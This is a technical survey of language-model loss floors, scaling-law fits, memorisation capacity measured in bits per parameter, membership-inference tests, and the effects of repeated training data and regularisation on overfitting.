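Scheibner and colleagues tested much longer contexts than Shannon could. They took 30,000 long strings from C4, a public collection of web text, and measured how four language models' loss per character changed as the context grew. The loss showed no sign of levelling off even at about 10,000 characters. The results for three of the models matched almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the decline is a property of the text and not of one model. But the loss fell far more slowly than on Hilberg's curve.

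About half of the decline came from a growing share of tokens becoming almost certain, with nearly zero entropy, as the context grew. The other half came from a slow decrease in the entropy of the remaining tokens.

They also looked for long-range structure without using a model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance. In C4, characters thousands of positions apart still carry a little information about each other, and each tenfold increase in distance removes only about a quarter of that information. A topic shared by the whole document would produce the same kind of correlation, so this doesn't prove that distant characters depend on each other directly.

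Loss also kept declining on English Wikipedia, but poetry had higher losses and seemed to reach a real plateau. Scheibner and colleagues say it is unclear whether such differences come from the genres or from the models' training data. They also found that a model learns to use distant context slowly. In their own training run, the loss at short contexts soon approached its final value while the loss at long contexts kept falling. A measured plateau could therefore be a limit of the model, and better models might make better use of long contexts.

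A single E for "English" therefore makes little sense. Kimi-K2-Base, another large public model, had a loss of 0.340 nats per byte on the recent documents that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used, and 0.442 on educational web text with only 512 bytes of context. Both the texts and the context lengths differ, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to the gap.

### Could the floor be zero?

A loss that is still falling at 10,000 characters could eventually approach zero, or could equally level off slightly below the last measurement. Scheibner and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question.

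The study of code by Luo and colleagues gives a more direct case for a floor of zero. The usual formula put the floor at 0.22 nats per token, while the more flexible Farseer law had a limit of zero. The Farseer law lets the benefit of more data depend on model size. It has more constants, and it fitted the 117 runs slightly better, with a mean error of 0.82% against 1.03%.

Luo and colleagues then trained three models with a larger budget, a little under twice the most that any combination of their earlier sizes would need:

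| Parameters | Training tokens | Measured loss | Usual formula | Farseer law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

The usual formula predicted too high a loss all three times, as one would expect if its floor of 0.22 were too high. The Farseer law's predictions were closer each time. This is decent evidence against a floor of 0.22 but weak evidence for a floor of zero, because the models' losses were still about 0.25.

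The formulas disagree at sizes that developers could reach. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of code, the usual formula predicts a loss of about 0.23 nats per token, and the Farseer law predicts about 0.07. A loss of 0.07 would mean that the model gives the correct token an average probability of 93% in code it has never seen, including the variable names and comments. That seems implausibly high, and the model is more than 250 times as large as any used to fit the law.

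Almost every long context in a finite corpus has a single continuation, so the lowest possible loss on the training set is very low. This does not mean that the irreducible loss on new text is zero, because that loss depends on all the continuations a context could have had, and the corpus usually contains only one of them.

Dice make the difference clear. In a record of a million rolls of a fair die, almost certainly no run of 20 rolls occurs twice. Each run of 20 therefore has exactly one continuation in the record, and a model could memorise them all and reach nearly zero loss. The next new roll would still have an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79 nats, however many past rolls the model could see. (By coincidence, this is close to the Epoch AI estimate of E.)

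A long context narrows down what comes next because it contains information about the topic and the author. Its uniqueness does not make the next word any more predictable. If a hundred people continued the same half-finished letter, they would not all choose the same next word, even though the letter exists only once.

### Why improvement slows down early

A training curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to a floor. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that the loss falls quickly early in training and then abruptly starts to fall more slowly, which they call loss deceleration. On log-log axes, the curve looks like two straight lines joined at a bend.

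One proposed explanation for why the loss falls more slowly later in training is zero-sum learning. Early on, most training examples push the parameters in compatible directions. Later, the gradients of different examples increasingly oppose each other, so a step that lowers the loss on some tokens raises it on others. If a step lowers the loss by 0.010 nats on half the tokens and raises it by 0.008 on the other half, the average loss falls by only 0.001, although the loss on each token changed by about nine times as much.

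Larger models reached the bend at a lower loss and improved faster after it. If the irreducible loss alone caused the slowdown, model size should not have these effects, because that loss is the same for every model on the same text. Mircea and colleagues suggest that a training method that reduced the conflict between examples might lower the loss without a bigger model. If such a method worked, it would be much stronger evidence that the conflict causes the slowdown than the fact that the two occur together.

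The bend also matters for estimates of E, because a curve that becomes less steep could easily be mistaken for one that is approaching a floor. The made-up curve on which Mlodozeniec and Frei's fits went wrong had the same shape, two straight lines on logarithmic axes. But it describes a series of finished models rather than the course of one training run, so the two are not the same phenomenon.

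### What a fitted curve can establish

Scaling laws are good at short extrapolations. The Farseer law's most accurate prediction for a larger model was off by about 0.1%, and the usual formula came within 3.5% for all three larger models. This is often accurate enough for a developer who wants to predict the loss of a somewhat larger run, and the value of E hardly matters for that purpose.

Estimates of the floor have been less reliable. In one comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use an earlier estimate of 0.437 nats per byte for the floor on C4, but two of the models they measured have lower losses, DeepSeek-V3-Base at 0.430 and GLM-4.5-Base at 0.417. The estimate may have been too high, or the models may have memorised some of this text, which has been on the web since 2019.

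A model's measured loss on new text is more reliable evidence of the irreducible loss than an extrapolation, because the irreducible loss cannot be higher than the loss a model has already achieved. Measuring it requires no formula, only a large enough sample of text the model hasn't seen. But it gives only an upper bound, which each better model can lower.

A model's own uncertainty can't be used to tell how close its loss is to the floor. In three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested, the average entropy of the predictions nearly equalled the loss at long contexts, as it would in a well-calibrated model, but weak models can be well calibrated too. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to correct the smallest Pythia model's probabilities using only its own predictions, its loss fell by less than 0.2%. Yet its loss is nearly three times that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, so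 it still had much to learn from the context.

Setting a lower bound would require evidence about the source of the text. Researchers could ask many people to continue the same passages and see how often their word choices differ, but this would measure variety among those people, not uncertainty about one known author. Without such evidence, the main reason to think that loss on ordinary text has a positive floor is that writers have choices. The fitted curves give only a rough idea of how high that floor is.

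## How much random text a model can store

A model needs stored information about its training text to get well below the irreducible loss, so how closely it can match that text depends on how many bits its parameters can hold. This capacity is hard to measure with real text, because a good prediction may come from memorisation or from general knowledge of the language. In random text, where every token is drawn independently from the vocabulary, one string carries no information about another, so any prediction better than chance must come from memorisation.

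### Random labels

Researchers first used this idea on networks that classify images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with 1.65 million parameters learned the assigned label for every image. It got 9.78% of new images right, which is chance. Trained on the true labels without any regularisation, the same network got 85.75% of new images right. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images and 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels with training settings that had not been adjusted for the task.

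These networks could fit random labels, so they are not too constrained to fit noise. Many researchers had assumed that such a constraint explained why networks do well on new examples. The puzzle, according to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), is that the algorithm generalises well even though the class of models it can learn is not simple.

The experiment did not find the limit of storage. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, and a random choice among ten classes carries 3.3 bits, so the labels held about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter. The images were also real, and *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained with random labels still learn properties of the images, which sometimes helps them on a later task.

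To find the limit, an experimenter has to add random data until the network can't take any more. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this with recurrent networks, an older type that processes its input one step at a time. Each random input had a random yes-or-no label. If a network gets a share p of b labels right, the information it has stored is

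b × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

This is b bits when every answer is right, zero when half are right, and 0.53 bits per label when 90% are right. An automatic search chose the number of examples and the training settings that maximized the total, often after thousands of training runs. The networks stored 3 to 6 bits per parameter, about 5 on average, and their design made little difference.

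### Memorisation as compression

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation as the number of bits saved in encoding a text when the trained model is available alongside a good general model, compared with using the general model alone. This number can be calculated from the two models' losses, because a model's total loss on a text, in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gives the text, and encoding the text with that model takes about that many bits. When both models are available, the encoder can use whichever gives the text the higher probability.

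With ordinary text, the result depends on the choice of general model. Random text removes that choice because the best general model is known to give every token the same probability. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. If a trained model encodes a string in 100 bits, it has memorised 604 bits of it.

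The researchers trained transformers of the GPT-2 design, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on datasets of random strings of many sizes. Each run lasted a million steps. The models memorised small datasets completely, so the number of memorised bits grew in proportion to the size of the dataset. Past a certain size, the total stopped growing. This maximum is the model's capacity, and it rose almost linearly with the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A later version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same figure.

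A model with a million parameters would then have a capacity of 3.6 million bits. If it stored everything up to that point and nothing beyond, its training loss would look like this:

| Strings in the training set | Bits in the set | Bits stored | Training loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 0 |
| 5,100 | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 0 |
| 10,200 | 7.2 million | 3.6 million | 5.5 |
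| 100,000 | 70.4 million | 3.6 million | 10.4 |

Random guessing gives a loss of 11 bits per token. With 100,000 strings, the model has stored as much as it can, but its loss is barely lower than that. The training-set floor is close to zero in all four cases, because random strings of this length almost never share more than their first few tokens. The cases differ in whether the model has enough capacity to reach that floor.

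Most of these models used the 16-bit format bfloat16. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory, the average capacity rose only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The number format is therefore not what limits how much these models can store.

### Why other estimates are lower

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual information language models can store. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Excluding the name, the facts about each person contain 47.6 bits of information. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3.

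The count includes only the names and the facts, so it leaves out whatever capacity the model uses to learn the sentences around them. The count for Morris and colleagues' random strings includes every token. The amount of training matters too. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the figure fell to 1 bit per parameter. Morris and colleagues repeated their data far more often. By a rough calculation from their batch size of 2,048, they made about 20,000 passes through a dataset just large enough to fill one of their biggest models.

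Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the parameters of finished models. Rounding to 8 bits each had almost no effect on storage, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the measurement on models that run their input through the same layers four times. It again found about 2 bits per parameter with or without the loop, so extra computation with the same parameters evidently does not increase how much a model can store.

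Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models much more intensively in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They used random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), showed the model all of them at every step for up to 40,000 steps, and searched widely for the best settings. The smallest models they found that got every fact right stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, counting all parameters, for sets of 1,560 facts or more.

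From the same runs, they also conclude that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and they argue that earlier studies found a linear relation because of limited tuning and training. The logarithmic relation holds for the transformer's layers alone, without the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. At the largest size, 49,920 facts, the layers had only 4,617 parameters, while the facts amounted to about 700,000 bits. Storing them all in the layers would take about 150 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which had 99% of the parameters and grew with the number of facts. With the table included, the bits per parameter level off near 2, and the relation looks roughly linear again.

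The lowest estimate comes from Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. They followed the method of Morris and colleagues with very small transformers, of about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and found 0.785 bits per parameter (0.83 if the fitted line must pass through zero). Their models had to learn one random label after four random tokens, so only one token in five counted. Song and Ye also used strong weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, and both make exact fitting harder. They did not test which of these differences lowers the figure, and they describe it as the storage their models achieved, not as an upper limit for the design.

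| Study | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Random yes-or-no labels, recurrent networks | about 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all correct | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | about 1 |
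| Song and Ye | Random labels, strong regularisation | about 0.8 |

Capacity is a maximum, so a low estimate from a restrictive method does not contradict a higher one. The safer upper bound on what a transformer can memorise is 3.6 bits per parameter, though a model probably stores less in a real training run.

### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Suppose its training set has 15 trillion tokens. Real text carries far less information per token than random text because much of it is predictable. If Epoch AI's estimate of the irreducible loss is right, each token carries 1.82 nats, or 2.6 bits, of information that even a perfect general model could not predict. The training set would then hold about 39 trillion bits of unpredictable information, and the model could store about 0.07%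 of it.

This rests on several assumptions:

- The figure of 3.6 carries over to a model 400 times larger than any on which Morris and colleagues measured it.
- The estimate of 2.6 bits, which comes from another corpus and another tokenizer, is roughly right for this one.
- The corpus has no duplicates. Repeated text carries less new information, so more of it would fit.
- The model spends all its capacity on particular texts. In fact it also needs parameters for grammar, general facts and everything else it has learned, so this assumption makes the estimate too high.

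The conclusion would hold even if all of these figures were far off. A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits, so 8 billion of them can hold at most 128 billion bits, which is 0.3% of the information assumed to be in the text. If the text carried a tenth as much information as assumed, only 0.7% of it would fit at 3.6 bits per parameter.

Capacity also limits how far memorisation can lower the training loss. Spread over 15 trillion tokens, 29 billion bits come to 0.0019 bits per token, or 0.0013 nats. Even after training, the model's average loss on its own training set can be at most that far below the irreducible loss. A near-zero training loss is out of reach for it, whatever the optimiser does. For models with fewer training tokens per parameter, the limit is looser:

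| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Largest share that fits | Largest cut in average loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.07% | 0.0013 |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 | 3.7% | 0.07 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 6.9% | 0.12 |
| 8 billion | 11 billion | 1.4 | 100% | 1.8 |

A model can store all of its random training text only if there are fewer than about 1.4 tokens per parameter. The small experiments in which models fitted their data almost perfectly were in or near this range, while large training runs use far more tokens per parameter.

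Even a tiny share of an enormous corpus can be a lot of text. Twenty-nine billion bits would be enough to store 11 billion tokens exactly, or roughly 85,000 novels of 100,000 words each. The calculation gives an upper limit on the total stored, but not how the model divides that total among documents. The model could store a little about every document, or all of a few thousand books and nothing of most other texts.

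### What happens with real text

In the second half of their study, Morris and colleagues replaced the random strings with 64-token pieces of web text, with all duplicates removed. For the general model, they used a stronger language model trained on much more text. Anything the small model had learned about language in general therefore did not count as memorization, because the stronger model had learned it too.

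As with random strings, the number of memorised bits at first rose with the size of the training set, until it approached the model's capacity. On larger sets it fell, whereas with random strings it had levelled off. The model predicted new text increasingly well, and its advantage over the stronger model on its own training text shrank.

The loss on held-out text changed direction near the same point. It rose as the training set grew toward the model's capacity, then dropped quickly once the set exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern double descent because, in its full form, the error on new examples falls, rises to a peak and falls again. It usually appears when they enlarge a model on fixed data, with the peak where the model can only just fit its training set. Morris and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and enlarged the data. Because they had estimates, in bits, of both the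 model's capacity and the information in the text, they could predict where the turn should come, and it came where the two were about equal.

They suggest that a model with no room left to store separate texts has to use patterns that many texts share, and that these patterns also help it predict new text. This is plausible, but running out of room can't be the only reason models generalise. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where a compact rule gives every answer. Some models learned the rule straight away, although they had more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers. Larger models memorised the answers first and learned the rule later.

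Song and Ye explain the difference by speed. They measured how long each model took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorise a random set with the same number of bits. The model size at which the two times matched was a good guide to the size at which memorising began, although it was typically about 48% too high. Memorising also slowed sharply as a model filled up. According to their fitted curve, a set that takes up a tenth of a model's capacity needs about 37 epochs to memorise, and one that takes up half needs about 3,100. These numbers won't transfer to a chatbot, because language has no single rule that predicts every token and the models tested were tiny. But they make it doubtful that one pass through a corpus could fill a model with exact copies, even if there were room.

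### Telling training texts from new ones

If a model has stored something about a text, its loss on that text should be lower than it would otherwise be. A membership test uses this to predict whether a text was in the training set. The simplest version predicts yes whenever the loss is below some threshold.

Morris and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the success of this test from the model's capacity divided by the number of training texts. Their measure is the F1 score, which combines how many of the yes guesses are right with how many of the training texts the test finds. In their formula, 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. They fitted the curve on small models and then checked it on two GPT-2 models with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters, choosing the sizes of the training sets to give three predicted scores:

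| Capacity per 64-token text | Predicted score | Observed, 124 million | Observed, 1.56 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The predictions are good at both ends and too high in the middle, where the curve is steepest. The model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has a capacity of only 0.12 bits per 64-token text. Its predicted score is 0.5, so loss alone does not distinguish its average training text from a new one.

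Some texts are harder to predict than others, and these differences hide small traces of storage from a test that applies one loss threshold to every text. A test called LiRA can find more by judging each text separately. It takes the target model's loss on a text and checks whether that loss is closer to those of reference models that trained on the text or to those of reference models that did not. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used LiRA with 128 reference models trained on random halves of a large collection.

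They applied it to models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They measured AUC, the probability that a random training text gets a higher score than a random new one, so 0.5 is again chance. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Bigger models did not consistently have higher AUCs, and a model with 489 million parameters had the lowest. Training a 44-million-parameter model on half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, although the total number of training tokens was the same.

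So one pass leaves a detectable trace at 20 tokens per parameter. This fits the capacity estimate, which allows up to 72 bits for a 400-token text at that ratio. At 1,875 tokens per parameter, the estimate allows less than 1 bit, but Hayes and colleagues did not test anything close to that. High scores from this test also call for caution, because *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that its guesses that a text was in the training data become much less reliable when the model is well protected against overfitting and few of the candidates were in that data.

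### From small models to large ones

Experiments with random strings measure how much a model can store when it has nothing else to learn. In a real corpus, texts compete for capacity, so how much of one text the model stores depends on the others, which an average in bits per parameter does not capture. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as many tokens of junk, the amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker in front of every useful text, much as a web address might identify an encyclopedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

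The network's design could also affect how much a model can store. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, a model with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size. Their largest models had about half a billion parameters, so applying this result to much larger models is also an extrapolation.

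There is less direct evidence from larger models. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters memorised random strings of 1,024 tokens. They learned strings embedded in ordinary text as quickly as isolated ones, while also improving at predicting natural language. Each string holds at most about 16,000 bits, so the experiment confirms that large models can store random text but does not come close to testing their limit.

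*Hubble* (2025) tests conditions closer to real training. Its core experiment planted chosen texts in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and compared corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models memorized the same planted text less well when they trained on the larger corpus, which the study calls dilution. This would be expected from the capacity estimates, though the experiment does not give a figure in bits per parameter. Even the larger corpus gave the 8-billion-parameter model only about 62 tokens per parameter.

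## What repeated and rare text do to learning

When text is scarce, as in a specialised field or a language with little text online, developers usually train a model on the same text several times. A large model may then have enough capacity to store most of that text. The first passes improve its predictions of new text, but too many lead to overfitting. Some of the details it memorises are essential for predicting new text, and others are useless.

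### The first few repetitions

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, for up to 1,500 epochs. In one set of experiments, models of the same size trained on the same total number of tokens, but some repeated a smaller set of text to reach that total. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained on 178 billion tokens once.

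To describe how repeated text loses its value, they replaced the number of training tokens in the usual scaling law with a quantity called effective data:

Effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are equivalent to one pass through 3.7 times as much unique text, and sixteen epochs are equivalent to one pass through 10.5 times as much. More epochs can never raise this multiple above 16.

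The gains can be large when text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on only 100 million unique tokens, roughly the amount of web text available in Basque or Punjabi after filtering. Under the standard rule for a single epoch, a model trained on that much text should have about 7 million parameters. Larger models and more epochs cut the held-out loss by more than half, although the best results took about 7,000 times as much compute. A model can therefore learn much more from a small corpus than it does in a single pass.

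But effective data can only level off as the epochs increase, not fall, so the formula never predicts that repetition does harm. In some runs, such as those lasting 44 epochs, the loss began to rise midway through training, and the formula predicted a final loss that was much too low. Muennighoff and colleagues left this rise out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it.

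### When held-out loss starts to rise

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training with unlimited compute but limited text. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and varied the number of epochs. As the epochs increased, the training loss kept falling, while the held-out loss fell and then rose. By the capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, these models could store about twice as much unpredictable detail as their training set contained.

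Larger models overfitted too. Even with the learning rate and the number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher held-out loss than one with 600 million. When Kim and colleagues gave every model four epochs, the training loss fell steadily with size and the held-out loss still went up at the largest sizes. (The 1.4-billion-parameter model also had fewer layers than the one with 600 million, which may have contributed.)

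A likely mechanism is overconfidence, as in the earlier example of numbered sentences. In every epoch, the model sees the same single continuation of each long context and learns to give it a still higher probability, even where the writer could easily have chosen another word.

### A formula with a penalty

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm to the scaling law as a separate term. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their formula is

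L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and U and R have the same meaning as before. The first three terms are the usual scaling law, with every repeated token counted as if it were new. The last term is the penalty, and P is a fitted constant, about 0.023 nats with the usual weight decay of 0.1. Another epoch therefore lowers the data term and raises the penalty.

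Doubling the repetitions doubles the penalty. Going from two epochs to three counts as a doubling, because R counts only the passes after the first. Doubling the parameters also doubles the penalty, although it shrinks the term for limited model size by about 19%. Doubling the unique tokens halves the penalty and shrinks the data term by about 26%. If the parameters and the unique tokens both double, the penalty stays the same, because it depends on them only through their ratio, which also determines how much of the text fits into the model's capacity.

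The simple formula explains 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with more than one epoch, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A more detailed version with four fitted constants explains 99%. In that version, doubling the repetitions multiplies the penalty by 3.2, doubling the parameters multiplies it by 2.5, and doubling the unique tokens cuts it by 45%. These are its predictions for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, in nats per token:

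| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.046 | 0.005 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 3.21 |
| 12 | 0.486 | 0.288 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 3.41 |

The second epoch lowers the data term by 0.36 nats and adds almost nothing to the penalty. Between the eighth epoch and the sixteenth, the data term falls by another 0.15 nats but the penalty grows by 0.35, so the model gets worse.

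Lovelace and colleagues then tested the formulas as advice. They took 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2×10^19 operations, asked each formula for the best combination of model size and epochs, and trained the models it recommended. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the held-out loss, so lower is better:

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
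| Usual scaling law, repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Penalty, detailed version | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The model with 2.2 billion parameters had a loss of 2.88 nats, and the one with 700 million had 3.02. The detailed formula predicts 2.91 and 3.05, which is close given that the larger model is about twice the size of any used to fit the formula. The simple formula predicts about 2.97 for both, so it shows the direction of each effect but isn't reliable enough for choosing between such different designs.

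The result contradicts the earlier advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the scaling law, which Muennighoff and colleagues took from the Chinchilla runs, where the training setup was different. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, while refitted constants explain 99%. With the refitted constants, the effective-data formula also predicts that larger models and fewer epochs work better.

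### Reducing the harm

#### Weight decay

Strong weight decay makes repetition much less harmful. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, the constant P fell from 0.023 to 0.007. At a weight decay of 3.0, P was 0.0008.

Stronger weight decay also raises the loss after a single epoch, so it helps only if the developer repeats the text enough. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 operations, the best design under strong weight decay was a model with 1 billion parameters trained for six epochs, which reached a perplexity of 20.3. The design recommended under the usual setting, a model with 3 billion parameters trained for two epochs, reached 23.1.

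The fitted value of E also rose with weight decay, from 1.84 nats at 0.1 to 2.05 at 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0. The text was the same each time, so its irreducible loss cannot have changed. A fitted E evidently also reflects some of the limits of the training method, which is another reason to treat it as a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay separately for each model size. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and rose to 3.2, which is 32 times the usual setting, for models with 600 million or more. With this tuning, larger models were always better. The fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43 on 200 million tokens, compared with 3.75 for the best model under the usual weight decay. So weak regularisation had caused held-out loss to rise with model size, as Muennighoff and colleagues had suspected.

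#### Batch size

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that batch size matters too. Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. With 512 sequences per batch, the best held-out loss was 3.124, after eight epochs. With 64 sequences, it was 2.977, after 20 epochs.

Late in training, the run with large batches had a lower loss on its training text but a higher loss on held-out text than the run with smaller batches. According to Min, a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which to change the parameters, and this noise makes it harder to fit individual texts exactly. But batches of 16 sequences also overfitted, probably because they allow many more training steps per epoch.

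Cutting the text into different sequences in each epoch also helped. With batches of 512, this lowered the best held-out loss from 3.205, for sequences in a fixed order, to 3.064. After further changes to the training recipe, the model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving for 32 epochs, and one with 153 million for 240. The number of epochs at which repetition becomes harmful therefore depends on the training recipe, even for one model and one corpus. Tuning the weight decay mattered less once the batch size was right, which suggests that the two have partly the same effect.

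#### Ensembles

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, noticed that the penalty formula oddly predicts that the best loss on 100 million unique tokens falls until the compute budget reaches 10^18 to 10^19 operations, then rises with more compute. They attribute this partly to the fixed weight decay. In their own fits, the best weight decay grows by about 60% when epochs double and by about 30% when parameters double, and it nearly halves when unique tokens double.

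Scaling the weight decay this way lowered the loss, but the loss still rose at the largest budgets. It kept falling only with the addition of an ensemble. An ensemble is a set of models that start from different random parameters and train separately on the same text, and its prediction is the average of theirs. With both changes, the loss fell below 3.20 nats at 10^20 operations. The earlier recipe's best loss was 3.35 nats.

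Kim and colleagues had already found that averaging three models with 300 million parameters each gave a loss below 3.43, which they estimated as the limit for a single model of any size. The models that worked best in a large ensemble were trained for twice as many epochs as the models that did best alone, with half the weight decay, so each overfitted more. If each model overfits in its own way, averaging cancels much of the error and keeps what the models have in common. A model that predicts new text badly can therefore still have learned a lot about the source of that text.

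An experiment with a single model supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues generated text from an overfitted model whose held-out loss was 3.71, mixed it with the original training text, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model's loss was 3.44, compared with 4.07 for a model trained on the generated text alone.

### Stopping at the entropy

These methods limit overfitting indirectly, whereas the training rule that Badger and Neligeorge proposed in November 2025 acts directly on each token's loss. It minimises the distance between that loss and the token's estimated entropy. Suppose the estimate for a token is 2 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%. Training then raises the token's probability if the model gives it 5%, but lowers it if the model gives it 40%, where ordinary training would keep pushing it toward 100%.

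They tested the rule in conditions that invite overfitting, with a model of about 75 million parameters and a training set of about 50 million tokens. All four runs used early stopping, and these are the lowest held-out losses in nats per token:

| Training rule | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 3.515 | 3.440 |
| Estimated entropy as target | 3.364 | 3.280 |

The improvement of about 0.16 nats is substantial, but Badger and Neligeorge did not compare their rule with carefully tuned weight decay, which produced even larger gains in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Some of the improvement may also come from knowledge passed on by the model that estimated the entropies, which Badger and Neligeorge chose because it generalises well.

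The theorem that a training loss below the entropy must worsen predictions of new text is less convincing than the experiment. The proof applies Gibbs' inequality to the training text and the new text together. This is valid for probabilities fixed before the text is sampled, but a trained model's probabilities depend on its training text.

A counterexample to the proposed rule is a predictor that checks whether the last 100 tokens match a passage in its training set. If they do, it gives the stored continuation a probability of nearly 1. Otherwise, it uses the true probabilities of the source. Its training loss is far below the entropy, yet its held-out loss is almost the lowest possible, because new text very rarely repeats 100 tokens of a training set. Storing text therefore does harm only when a model applies what it stored to contexts where it does not hold. Neural networks don't separate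 those contexts from the others as neatly as this predictor does, so the rule could still be useful in practice.

### Why some details have to be memorised

The counterexample shows only that memorising can be harmless. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that it is sometimes necessary. The argument is about classification, where a model has to label each example correctly, and it depends on how often rare kinds of example occur.

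Suppose a model has to learn which of ten districts each of a country's 50,000 villages belongs to, and the villages' names give no clue. The training set has 50,000 sentences, each of which names a village and its district. A few villages come up often and most come up rarely. Their frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common village comes up a tenth as often as the most common one. About 17% of the sentences then name a village that appears nowhere else in the training set.

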